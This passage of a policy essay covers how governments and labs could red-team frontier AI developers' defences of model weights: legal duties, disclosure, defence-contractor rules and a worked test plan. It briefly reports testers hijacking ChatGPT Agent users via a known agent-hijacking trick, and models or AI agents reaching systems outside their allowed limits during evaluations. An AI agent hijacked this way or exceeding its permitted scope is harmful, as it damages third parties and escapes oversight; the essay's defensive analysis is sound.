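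An order doesn't guarantee a prompt repair. The agency that CISA attacked in a 2023 test was slow to patch its web server even after CISA's warning. But CISA knew about the delay and could press the agency about it.

| Step | Federal network | Private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who can require a test | Congress, through the Pentagon or CISA | Nobody, unless a law or a contract says so |
| Who sets the limits | The testers and the network's owner; CISA can hunt for threats unannounced | The lab, and every other company whose systems the testers might touch |
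| Who gets the report | The owner, the testing office, Congress and GAO | Whoever the lab chooses |
| Who can order repairs | A superior officer or, for civilian agencies, the Department of Homeland Security | The chief executive and the board |
| What the public learns | Yearly summaries and anonymous case reports | Whatever the lab publishes |

At a lab, only the board can overrule a chief executive who postpones a repair. The finding about later assessments therefore depends on managers wanting the repairs made, and Operator B's managers at first did not.

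### The same steps at a private company

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access someone else's computer without authorisation, so a commercial red team needs the owner's consent. The act exempts lawfully authorised work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but the National Security Agency (NSA) would still need separate legal authority to break into an American company. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, also protects companies. In practice, a government red team would need the consent of the lab and of any cloud provider whose systems it wanted to attack.

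A lab has several reasons to refuse government testing. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a third RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity and compared the security rules of other industries. They expect labs to worry that government testers would see the labs' intellectual property or customer data, disrupt the labs' work, or find weaknesses that bring more scrutiny from officials.

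Under trade-secret law, a company can keep its legal protection when it shows a secret to someone who has promised confidentiality, and a federal employee who leaks one without authority commits a crime. But the law can't make a training method secret again once it has leaked. If a tester described the method in a report, the report would sit on a government network, and red teams have been breaking into government networks for two decades.

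The report also creates a risk in court. If a lab postpones a repair and someone then steals the model, people harmed by the theft could use the report to argue that managers knew of the danger. Lawyers can't always keep such documents confidential. After a 2019 theft of customer data from the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to give its investigators' report to the customers who were suing it. A court might treat a red-team report written before any theft differently, but a cautious lawyer could still advise a lab to put as little as possible in writing.

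Without a duty to disclose, a company can keep even a real break-in from the public. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its AI systems. OpenAI told its employees and board, but the public learned of the break-in only the next year, from the New York Times. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cites the incident as a reason for the government to help the labs.

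How much a lab's silence about its tests reveals depends on how often a well-defended lab would publish. Suppose half of all labs are strong and half are weak, and a weak one publishes its results 10% of the time. If strong labs publish 60% of the time, the chance that a silent lab is weak is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69.

If strong labs publish only 15% of the time, the answer is 0.51, barely above the 0.5 one would assume beforehand. The figures are invented, but this second case is closer to present practice. A lab's silence would be informative only if labs normally published.

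CISA avoided the problem by not naming Operators A and B. This works where thousands of organisations could fit the description. But so few companies train frontier models that readers would soon guess which one an anonymous account described, and a lab would have to agree to publication knowing this.

Classified intelligence is even harder to share. Mitch and colleagues say that one of the main advantages government testers could offer a lab is that military red teams use secret reporting about foreign attackers. But if testers got in with a method copied from that reporting, they could explain it fully only to staff with security clearances, in a room approved for classified discussions. Google already handles classified data, but newer labs may have few cleared staff or approved rooms. Clearances generally go to US citizens, and many AI researchers are foreign-born. A lab's security chief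 could therefore learn that the testers had copied a file but not learn enough to stop the next attempt.

Mitch and colleagues suggest giving more lab staff security clearances, or writing "tearlines", short unclassified summaries that omit anything that would reveal the source. A tearline might warn that a foreign intelligence service is sending fake job offers to engineers who manage model weights, without explaining how an agency found out. One person from the industry told them that the government shares too much technical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security.

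### Tests of models and tests of labs

Government scientists already work closely with the labs, but most of this work concerns models rather than the labs' defences. In a model test, scientists find out what the model can do, such as write attack software or help someone make a biological weapon. In a test of a lab's defences, a red team tries to break into the company and copy or change something. A model could be harmless or very dangerous regardless of how well its lab is protected.

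The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs much of the model testing. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let it examine unreleased models, and the Trump administration has since extended the programme to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, according to Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the national security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. A developer may give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, in consultation with CISA and other offices. The order also rules out compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

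*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the White House had not at that point disclosed the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set by law. Even that framework would cover model evaluation but not the security of the companies that make the models.

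The NSA also wants the models for its own use. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference, but he did not say whether any company had given the agency an unreleased one. According to Defense One, access could mean using a model through the company's own service or running a version inside a government environment. Running it in a government environment could put the weights in one more place, so a programme meant to reduce the danger from a model could slightly raise the chance of its theft.

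Rohan Kodialam, who runs Sphinx AI, told PYMNTS (*White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*) that capability and control are different problems, and that organisations are wrong to treat a passed government test as proof of safety. The two problems are connected, though, because a developer whose model turns out to be a very capable hacker has to guard the weights against stronger attackers than before. The NSA's tests could therefore help decide which labs most need a red team.

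Government researchers have come closer to a security test when examining products. In 2025 an American team found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CyberScoop reports that the team could take over another user's agent about half the time by combining the flaws with a known trick for hijacking AI agents. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. That year the UK AI Security Institute also tested whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the usual restrictions, and internal policy guidance.

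OpenAI evidently trusts some government testers with material that it keeps from the public, which weakens the idea that no lab would let them in. But these testers were examining products and safeguards, not trying to steal a model. No agency or lab appears to have published results from a government red team's attack on a lab's own network. Such a test may have taken place in secret, since the NSA tests military suppliers and several labs have Pentagon contracts. The unidentified assessors behind the SL3 ratings reported in December 2026 might also have been officials.

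### What could create a duty

Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that the president probably can't order the labs to submit even their models for vetting. They consider the Defense Production Act of 1950 the most plausible basis for such an order, but argue that compelled vetting fits none of the act's powers well. Under the act, the government can require companies to give priority to defence contracts, can offer incentives for producing critical goods, and can gather information about the country's industrial base, including by inspecting companies' records and property.

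The power to gather information seems to suit questions about a lab's security somewhat better, because its purpose is to find weak points in industries that matter for defence. President Biden used the act that way in 2023, when he ordered developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights, physically and against hackers, and to share the results of safety tests. Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Even under Biden's reading, the labs only had to describe their protections, and a government attempt to break in would go much further.

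Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, has since asked for similar information. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to obtain the companies' model weights, and on their measures to prevent this. Alper notes that few thefts of weights are known. The answers could show whether this is because attackers rarely try, because they fail, or because companies conceal thefts or don't notice them. The companies did not immediately comment, and Khanna can't compel them to answer, because his party did not control the committee and a minority member can't issue subpoenas alone.

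The day before, Trump had said that technology executives had agreed to voluntary standards. The resulting White House accord provides for an outside auditor, but a company that signs can still decline to cooperate without breaking a law. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which would be harder to avoid, though Congress could override the state law before then. Neither kind of audit will reveal much about how well a lab can resist a foreign state unless it covers security and the auditor may bring in people to attack the network. An accountant can confirm that a lab has a policy on stolen passwords without finding out whether a stolen password gives access to the model weights.

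California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to report some serious incidents to the state. However, the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might never have to report a quiet theft by an intelligence service.

European officials have stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyber attacks. Developers could ignore Khanna's letter, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that refuse to answer its questions about security or give misleading answers, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models, but the Act doesn't plainly entitle it to send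 a red team into a developer's network.

American defence law comes closer to giving the government a right to test private systems by attacking them, but only for those the Pentagon buys. A lab can avoid both section 1553 and the AI security framework that Congress ordered in December 2025 by not selling to the military or by keeping its best model for internal use.

Legal duties can also lapse. From 2007, high-risk chemical plants had to meet federal security standards, and the government screened people with access to the plants against its list of suspected terrorists. The screening found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Congress let the programme expire in 2023.

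### Defence contractors

Companies that make weapons for the Pentagon are private, compete with one another and guard their trade secrets, yet they have accepted duties that AI labs have not. A standard contract clause requires contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information to follow a NIST list of security requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Pentagon long took companies' word that they complied, but it has begun to require outside assessments for some contracts under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification scheme. Contractors that work with classified information also need a facility clearance, which the government can withdraw.

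Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, agreed in 2022 to pay $9 million after a former employee alleged that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to win federal contracts. It did not admit liability. The case shows that an insider can enforce a security duty that officials have failed to check, provided that a contract or law imposes that duty.

Mitch and colleagues report that the contractors can also get free security testing from the NSA and share threat information, some of it classified, through an exchange the Pentagon runs. Labs with Pentagon contracts may already qualify for such services.

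A company that finds the requirements too burdensome can give up defence work, which limits how well these rules would work for labs. Some firms with fewer than 50 employees report that the requirements are a serious barrier to entry. A lab with large commercial sales could give up defence work more easily than a rocket maker whose main customer is the government, so the threat of losing a contract is weaker for the lab.

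The contractor rules also protect only the government's information, so they usually don't cover the weights of a general-purpose model that a lab trained with its own money. The main federal scheme for approving cloud services leaves a similar gap. Mitch and colleagues point out that a lab can offer its model to agencies through an approved cloud without applying the full set of controls to its development environment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached federal customers in 2026 through an approved service, but that approval is evidence about the service and doesn't settle how secure the weights were during training.

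Contract rules evidently didn't prevent the breaches of contractors' networks that DOT&E reported in fiscal 2019, but the Pentagon's checks were weak in those years, so it is hard to say how well the rules would have worked if properly enforced. The lesson about duties applies to a lab's work for the government, but it applies to the lab's model weights only if a contract or a law names them.

### Arguments about mandatory testing

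Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to improve security at labs, and their ratings are judgements based on interviews and experience in other industries.

| Approach | Who would test | What happens if the lab does not repair | Security achieved, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law for developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors, plus NSA or CISA red teams | Fines, suspension of training or release, public naming | High |
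| Security conditions for selling AI to federal agencies | Outside assessors | The lab loses its authorisation | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside auditors | The lab loses its certificate | Medium-low |
| Voluntary cooperation | NSA or CISA, if the lab invites them | Nothing | Low |

Only the first would let the government require a red-team test. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold Mitch and colleagues offer as an example. A lab would normally have 30 days to fix a critical weakness the inspectors found.

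Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to The Free Press Journal (2026). Brianna Rosen, whom UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* identifies as research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also wants more federal involvement. Neither, in these accounts, asks specifically for government red teams, but there is an economic argument for some form of compulsion. The lab pays for security, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to one that doesn't, and a rule that covers all labs reduces that disadvantage.

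Some people inside the labs accept the need for outside scrutiny. Daily Sabah reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems so they could assess both the models and the safety measures. If those measures include protecting model weights, his proposal comes close to a security test, though it would rely more on inspection than attack.

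The opponents' most serious worry is that the government would be tester, customer and adversary at the same time. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax its limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. In 2026 the administration also made Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, but later lifted the restriction. A company in that position could reasonably fear that an agency would use a list of the company's security weaknesses as leverage in the next dispute. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the parties agree beforehand on a test's scope and who may see the findings. Such an agreement would help with an honest agency but would be hard to enforce against a hostile one.

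Critics can also point to weaknesses in the government's own defences. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June 2026 that, according to the general who heads the NSA, an Anthropic tool had broken into almost all of the country's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". SecurityWeek reported an official as saying that the work was part of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative to secure important software. The NSA declined to comment. The Next Web (2026) cautions that the result came from a test and isn't evidence that an enemy had got in. Warner's second-hand summary of a secret test doesn't establish how many systems the tool broke into or what access the testers had at the start.

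Even if Warner was right, the government may still have good attackers, because breaking in and keeping others out require different skills and often different people. The bad record matters more for storing the test results, since an agency that can't protect its own secrets would be a poor place to keep a detailed account of how to steal from every leading lab.

Testers are also in short supply. Mitch and colleagues note that the efficiency reviews of early 2025 further cut CISA's red team. But there are very few labs to test. If a team of ten ran a six-month campaign against each of five labs every year, the work would take 25 person-years annually, which is small relative to the labs' budgets. The difficulty would be finding 25 people good enough to imitate a leading state without taking them from military networks that also need them.

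Fines might not persuade a rich lab to cooperate. For the worst violations, Mitch and colleagues give the example of a penalty that starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day, capped at perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A hypothetical lab with annual revenue of $20 billion that left a critical weakness open for two extra weeks would owe about $80 million, or 0.4% of its revenue. If the repair would have delayed an important training run, its managers might decide to pay. They would worry more about a regulator suspending training, but a regulator would probably hesitate to do that to a company the country was counting on to stay ahead of China. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries punish sparingly and mostly use the threat of punishment to get repairs made.

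The government could require a lab to hire an approved private red team and let a regulator see enough of the result to order repairs. The government would then hold fewer of the lab's secrets and need fewer scarce operators, and the military's certification scheme already relies on private assessors in much the same way. The lab would lose the classified intelligence, unless the private team had cleared staff and an agency willing to brief them. The test would probably be shorter, too. Mitch and colleagues estimate from the websites of commercial testing firms that engagements typically last two to three months, whereas CISA spent eight months on the federal agency. A legal duty with no minimum length might therefore produce tests that a patient foreign service could easily outlast.

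## Planning a test of an AI developer from government practice

A lab can commission a test without waiting for a law. Labs already let outsiders look for some kinds of weakness, usually through a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay people who report security flaws. OpenAI started one in 2023 and raised its top payment from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. Google has paid for reports about its websites since 2010 and opened a separate programme for its AI products in October 2025. Anthropic takes reports of ordinary security flaws and has also paid people who found ways round its models' safeguards. These terms may have changed.

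A lab learns about individual flaws from a bug bounty, but little about how it would fare against a patient intruder. Bounty hunters usually work from outside, on products the lab has listed, and the rules generally require them to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists. Nobody counts the hunters who tried and found nothing, so a month with few reports could mean that the software is secure or that few people looked.

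OpenAI went further in March 2025, announcing that it had hired the security firm SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its office, cloud and customer-facing systems. The results do not appear to be public. Other labs may commission similar work without announcing it.

Most of the other outside testing concerns models. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence institute RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe a growing group of organisations that check models for dangerous abilities, deception or weak safeguards. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised such evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but there is no agreement on how much access is sufficient. A lab that wants to know whether someone could steal its weights can learn more from government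 red teams.

### Fixing the plan in advance

DOT&E approves the operational test plan for each weapon it oversees before testing starts, and the armed service needs DOT&E's agreement to depart from that plan. In May 2025, DOT&E let the Air Force suspend one set of missions in the test of its new MH-139A helicopter. A lab could give a committee of its board the same power to approve test plans and changes to them. A security chief who sees a test going badly may be tempted to narrow it, and if nobody records the change, later readers will assume that the testers were allowed to attack the whole network.

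The plan should start with an objective that represents a loss the lab fears. For theft of model weights, a good objective is to copy a decoy file to a machine outside the lab. The decoy has the size and format of a model's weights but contains useless numbers. A chief executive can easily understand the result, and the testers never touch the real model. The lab has to store the decoy as it stores real weights, with the same permissions and some normal traffic. The testers would reach it too easily on a neglected server. If no employee ever opened it, any access would stand out and the defenders would look better than they are.

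Control of the central login system, which CISA's red teams gained at both infrastructure operators, is an easier objective. Testers usually reach it sooner, so even a short test produces a result, but the lab then has to guess whether an administrator could have reached the weights. The lab could make the decoy the main objective and login control a secondary one, and place a marked document among the research notes to represent its other secrets. A lab has less threat intelligence than military planners to guide its choice of targets, but it can use the records of its own incidents and near misses.

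### Where the testers begin

Testers who start outside the lab's network without an account face the same obstacles as a foreign intelligence service. Their attempts also show how well staff handle phishing and how quickly the lab patches its public servers. However, they may spend most of the contract getting in and have little time left to test the systems around the weights.

If the lab gives the testers an ordinary employee's account, it saves the time they would spend breaking in and learns about the defences that government results cast most doubt on. DOT&E wrote in fiscal 2022 that years of its work supported the zero trust assumption that an adversary is already inside the network. Starting inside also fits Anthropic's admission about sophisticated insiders. The drawback is that managers can dismiss the result by saying that nobody would have got that far.

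A plan can combine the two by starting the testers outside and having the lab give them an account if they have no access by an agreed date. The Pentagon does something similar when it gives the red team in an exercise access gained during a long campaign. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E also had red teams use access gained at some commands to target activity in other regions. The equivalent for a lab would be to start the testers with a contractor's or data supplier's account, since the people who misused Anthropic's models were contractors.

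### Which systems and for how long

Every exclusion from the scope needs a written reason. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarizes a RAND study that Irregular's chief executive co-wrote. It suggests that security teams use the study to update their view of the threats they face. A planner could go through RAND's 38 ways to get at weights and mark each as tested, tested in some other way, or left out. The planner would probably cover bribery and extortion in a tabletop discussion, in which managers talk through what they would do.

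If the cloud provider refuses to let testers attack its own layers, the lab's report should list those layers as untested.

Some of the lab's systems may be too busy to attack, since engineers will not want outside testers on a cluster during a training run that costs millions of dollars. The Pentagon has the same difficulty with its nuclear command networks, which lack the capacity to support operations and testing at once. DOT&E therefore paid for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older systems. A lab could copy the permissions and login arrangements of its training cluster, which are the parts an intruder would use, without copying the thousands of chips. Someone would have to check the copy against the original, because one wrong permission could add a false attack route or hide a real one.

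A campaign of several months is closer to what a state would do, but it gives the lab only one result. Several shorter attempts give a rough success rate, but only for hurried attackers. The Pentagon's programme uses both, and in fiscal 2025 it ran six persistent campaigns alongside its exercises. At a minimum, an attempt to steal the weights should last longer than it would take to copy them out under the lab's limit on outbound traffic.

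### Who among the defenders knows

Even in an unannounced test, a few people at the lab must know about it, including someone with the authority to stop it. Defenders who find something suspicious can report it as usual, and that person compares the report with the testers' log. If nothing in the log matches, the lab may have a real intruder. Because the test is secret, staff may lose a weekend to a false emergency and resent it.

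The alternative is a purple-team event, in which red attackers and blue defenders share what they see and check each fix together. DOT&E counted 12 cooperative network assessments, purple-team events and tabletop exercises in fiscal 2025. These events are cheap and quick because nobody has to hide, and a defender who missed an attack can ask the attacker what it looked like. They cannot show whether the defender would have noticed the attack without being told to look.

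An unannounced test should usually come before a purple-team event with the same testers, because otherwise the defenders will already know the testers' habits. A lab with a new security team might reasonably reverse the order, to avoid spending months of expensive testing on faults that two weeks of joint work would find.

### What to measure

Three times matter most, and the plan has to define when each clock starts and stops.

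- Time to reach the objective runs from the testers' first access to the moment they can read the decoy. The testers should record the time they need to copy it separately.
- Time to detection runs from the same first access until a member of staff opens an investigation into the testers' activity. An alarm that nobody reads does not count, because the federal agency that CISA tested had plenty of those.
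- Time to containment runs from detection until the testers have lost all their access. The testers have to confirm this, since defenders may think they have finished while an intruder still holds another machine.

Both sides need accurate clocks and full logs. DOT&E has supported work to standardise and automate the maps of what its red teams do, which would make it easier to match an attacker's action with the defenders' response. The lab would stop a theft in time if

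time to detection + time to containment < time to reach the decoy + time to copy it.

Suppose testers need 6 days to reach a one-terabyte decoy, and an outbound limit of 1 megabyte a second means that copying it out takes another 11.6 days. The defenders have 17.6 days to find and remove the testers. Without the limit, they might have little more than 6. A lab that reports its detection time should therefore also report how long the testers needed to reach and copy the decoy, so that readers can compare the two.

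### Who reads the report, and when the testers return

If only the security chief receives the report, the testers can be frank and repairs can start the same day, but the security chief, who is responsible for the weaknesses, also decides what everyone else hears about them. A board committee can more easily order an expensive repair and has less reason to hide the need for it. A lab could also divide the results, as the Pentagon does, and give the technical report to its security staff, the three times and the proposed repairs to its board, and a short statement to the public. The statement would help outsiders most if it gave the test's dates, starting point, length and exclusions, none of which would show a thief how to get in.

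The lab should put the retest date in the original contract, before anyone knows whether the findings are embarrassing. The date depends on how fast the lab changes its systems. Individual repairs can be checked within weeks, and a different team should carry out the full retest.

### Checking the limits before the start

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside companies' systems during evaluations because of set-up errors. The same can happen in a red-team test of a lab, because the people who write the test's limits often assume that the machines enforce them. An AI agent told to reach a target may also carry on after entering the wrong company's network, where a human tester may notice the company name and stop.

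The lab should check that the limits on the test work before the attack begins. Someone who did not build the set-up can confirm who owns every address on the permitted list. Operator A's own documents were wrong about this. The same person can then try to reach a harmless machine that the lab has placed outside the limits, and the attempt should fail. The lab also needs to rehearse stopping the test and to repeat these checks whenever the set-up changes.

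The testers are themselves a risk, and the RUSI report is most useful on this point. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts. They divide an evaluator's access to a closed model into three levels. At the lowest, the evaluator can only ask questions and read the answers. At the middle level, the evaluator can see some of the model's internal signals or adjust it, and at the highest, the evaluator can read the weights and the training data. They also rate how much each of seven types of access contributes to dangers such as model theft, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the contract.

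They rate risks as high, medium or low and call the ratings indicative. They rate access to the computing infrastructure high for stolen credentials and for lingering access, which they describe as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. They rate evaluation results high for accidental exposure. A red-team report on a lab's network would presumably be at least as sensitive, since it would describe a working route to the lab's secrets.

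The framework covers private evaluators of models, and Google supported the project, so it is neither a standard for network attacks nor wholly independent of the industry. But most of its controls would suit a red team:

- The lab checks the testers' own security before granting access, and screens the people involved.
- Each account opens only what the task requires and expires automatically.
- The lab logs the testers' sessions and reviews them.
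- The contract requires prompt notice of any breach, and destruction of the lab's data at the end.
- Someone works through a list when the test finishes and closes every account.

In the framework, the developer is responsible for all the technical controls and shares almost all the procedural and contractual ones with the evaluator. The risks these controls address have occurred before. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 after Meta sent it to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying model, and a tester apparently left behind the back door at Operator B.

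### An invented engagement

In this invented example, a lab wants to know whether an outsider could copy the weights of its unreleased model. Its board committee approves the plan on 18 January 2027. A one-terabyte decoy stands in for the weights, on a system with an outbound limit of 1 megabyte a second. The cloud provider refuses to let anyone attack its control plane, and the lab records this in the plan. On 22 February, a check of the test's limits finds that one address on the permitted list has gone back to the provider and may now belong to another customer, so the lab removes it.

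The testers make five attempts, each lasting up to four weeks, between 1 March and 18 July. Only four people at the lab know.

| Start | Starting point | Furthest point reached | Time to detection | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Outside | One employee's mailbox | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 29 March | Outside | None | Nothing to detect | – |
| 26 April | Employee's account | Source code | 16 days | 2 days |
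| 24 May | Employee's account | Source code and research notes | Not detected in 28 days | – |
| 21 June | Supplier's account | Software that manages staff laptops | 9 days | 6 hours |

No attempt reached the decoy file, so the testers have not shown what would happen if one did. On 19 July, still without warning the defenders, the lab puts the testers on a machine that can read the file, and they start copying it. A defender notices after 30 hours. The connection closes two hours later, by which time the testers have copied out 115 gigabytes, or 12% of the file.

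From 2 to 13 August the testers and defenders work together. They repeat the undetected attempt of 24 May and discover that an alarm had gone off on the second day, but it went to a team that had stopped reading such messages after a reorganisation. The lab assigns someone else to read them. When the testers try again, a defender responds in 40 minutes, though he was expecting them. The board receives its report on 3 September. A different team will begin the retest on 11 October.

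### Reading five clean results

The chief executive may want to tell the board that the weights are safe, because five attempts out of five failed. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before such a run became very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

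p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the testers fail all five attempts, the lab can say with 95% confidence only that their true success rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. At a true rate of 45%, they would still fail five times in a row in about one of every twenty such series.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still consistent at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
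| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 45% is an upper limit, so the true rate may well be much lower. But several details in the example weaken the evidence. Only three attempts began with inside access, so the limit is 63% for an attacker who already has an account. One team made all five attempts, probably with similar tools, so any skill it lacked was missing every time. The limit also applies only to attacks of up to four weeks by testers of this quality. The testers were still inside and unnoticed when the fourth attempt ended, so that failure shows only that four weeks were not enough.

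No lab will pay for 59 attempts to steal its weights. It can learn more by recording times, which are informative even when every attempt fails. In the four attempts that gained access, the detection times were 3, 9 and 16 days and more than 28, so the median is 12.5 days. If the lab dropped the undetected attempt because it has no exact time, the average would be 9.3 days, which would make the defenders look better by leaving out their worst result. In two of the four attempts, the testers stayed inside longer than the 11.6 days needed to copy the file. The lab therefore depended heavily on the barriers around the decoy and on the copying alarm, which has worked once.

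The board should hear that a moderately skilled team with an employee's account could read source code for weeks but did not reach the model weights within four weeks, and that nobody has tested the provider's control plane.

### How a plan goes wrong

The scope of a test can leave out the most likely route of attack. Comparing the exclusions with the lab's own incident records often reveals this. If the last two incidents began with contractors but the testers could use only employees' accounts, the test missed the route those incidents took. Testers' requests that managers refused are another sign, and the report should list them. In the invented engagement, the obvious omission is the provider.

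Weak testers are harder to spot because their failure looks like a strong defence. One sign is that every attempt stops at the same early obstacle. Another is that the defenders catch everything with rules written for well-known tools. DOT&E has funded a way to alter the recognisable features of its red teams' tools so that virus scanners miss them, as they would probably miss an advanced attacker's tools. A lab can ask its testers whether they can do the same.

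If two teams test the same network separately, the overlap in their findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's weaknesses. If it was equally likely to find any weakness on the network, its 10 are about a third of the total, so the total would be about 30. Together the teams found 18, so about 12 would remain. The real number remaining is probably higher, because a weakness that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other too.

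A finding that nobody has retested tends to appear in the lab's list of repairs as closed by an engineer, with no retest date. When DOT&E repeats a recommendation, it names the earlier annual reports that included it, so a reader can see that DOT&E has been advising the Air Force on the KC-46A tanker's remaining serious deficiencies since fiscal 2023. A lab's board could ask for the same kind of note beside every old finding.

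The last mistake is to treat a passed test as a certificate. Signs of this are that a press release or sales document mentions the test without its date, starting point or exclusions, or that a manager cites it to turn down a later test. Testers can make this harder by refusing to give a verdict they cannot support. DOT&E gave no judgement of an F-22 fighter upgrade's effectiveness in combat because the testing had been inadequate. A lab's contract should let its red team report that testing was inadequate to judge the security of the model weights.
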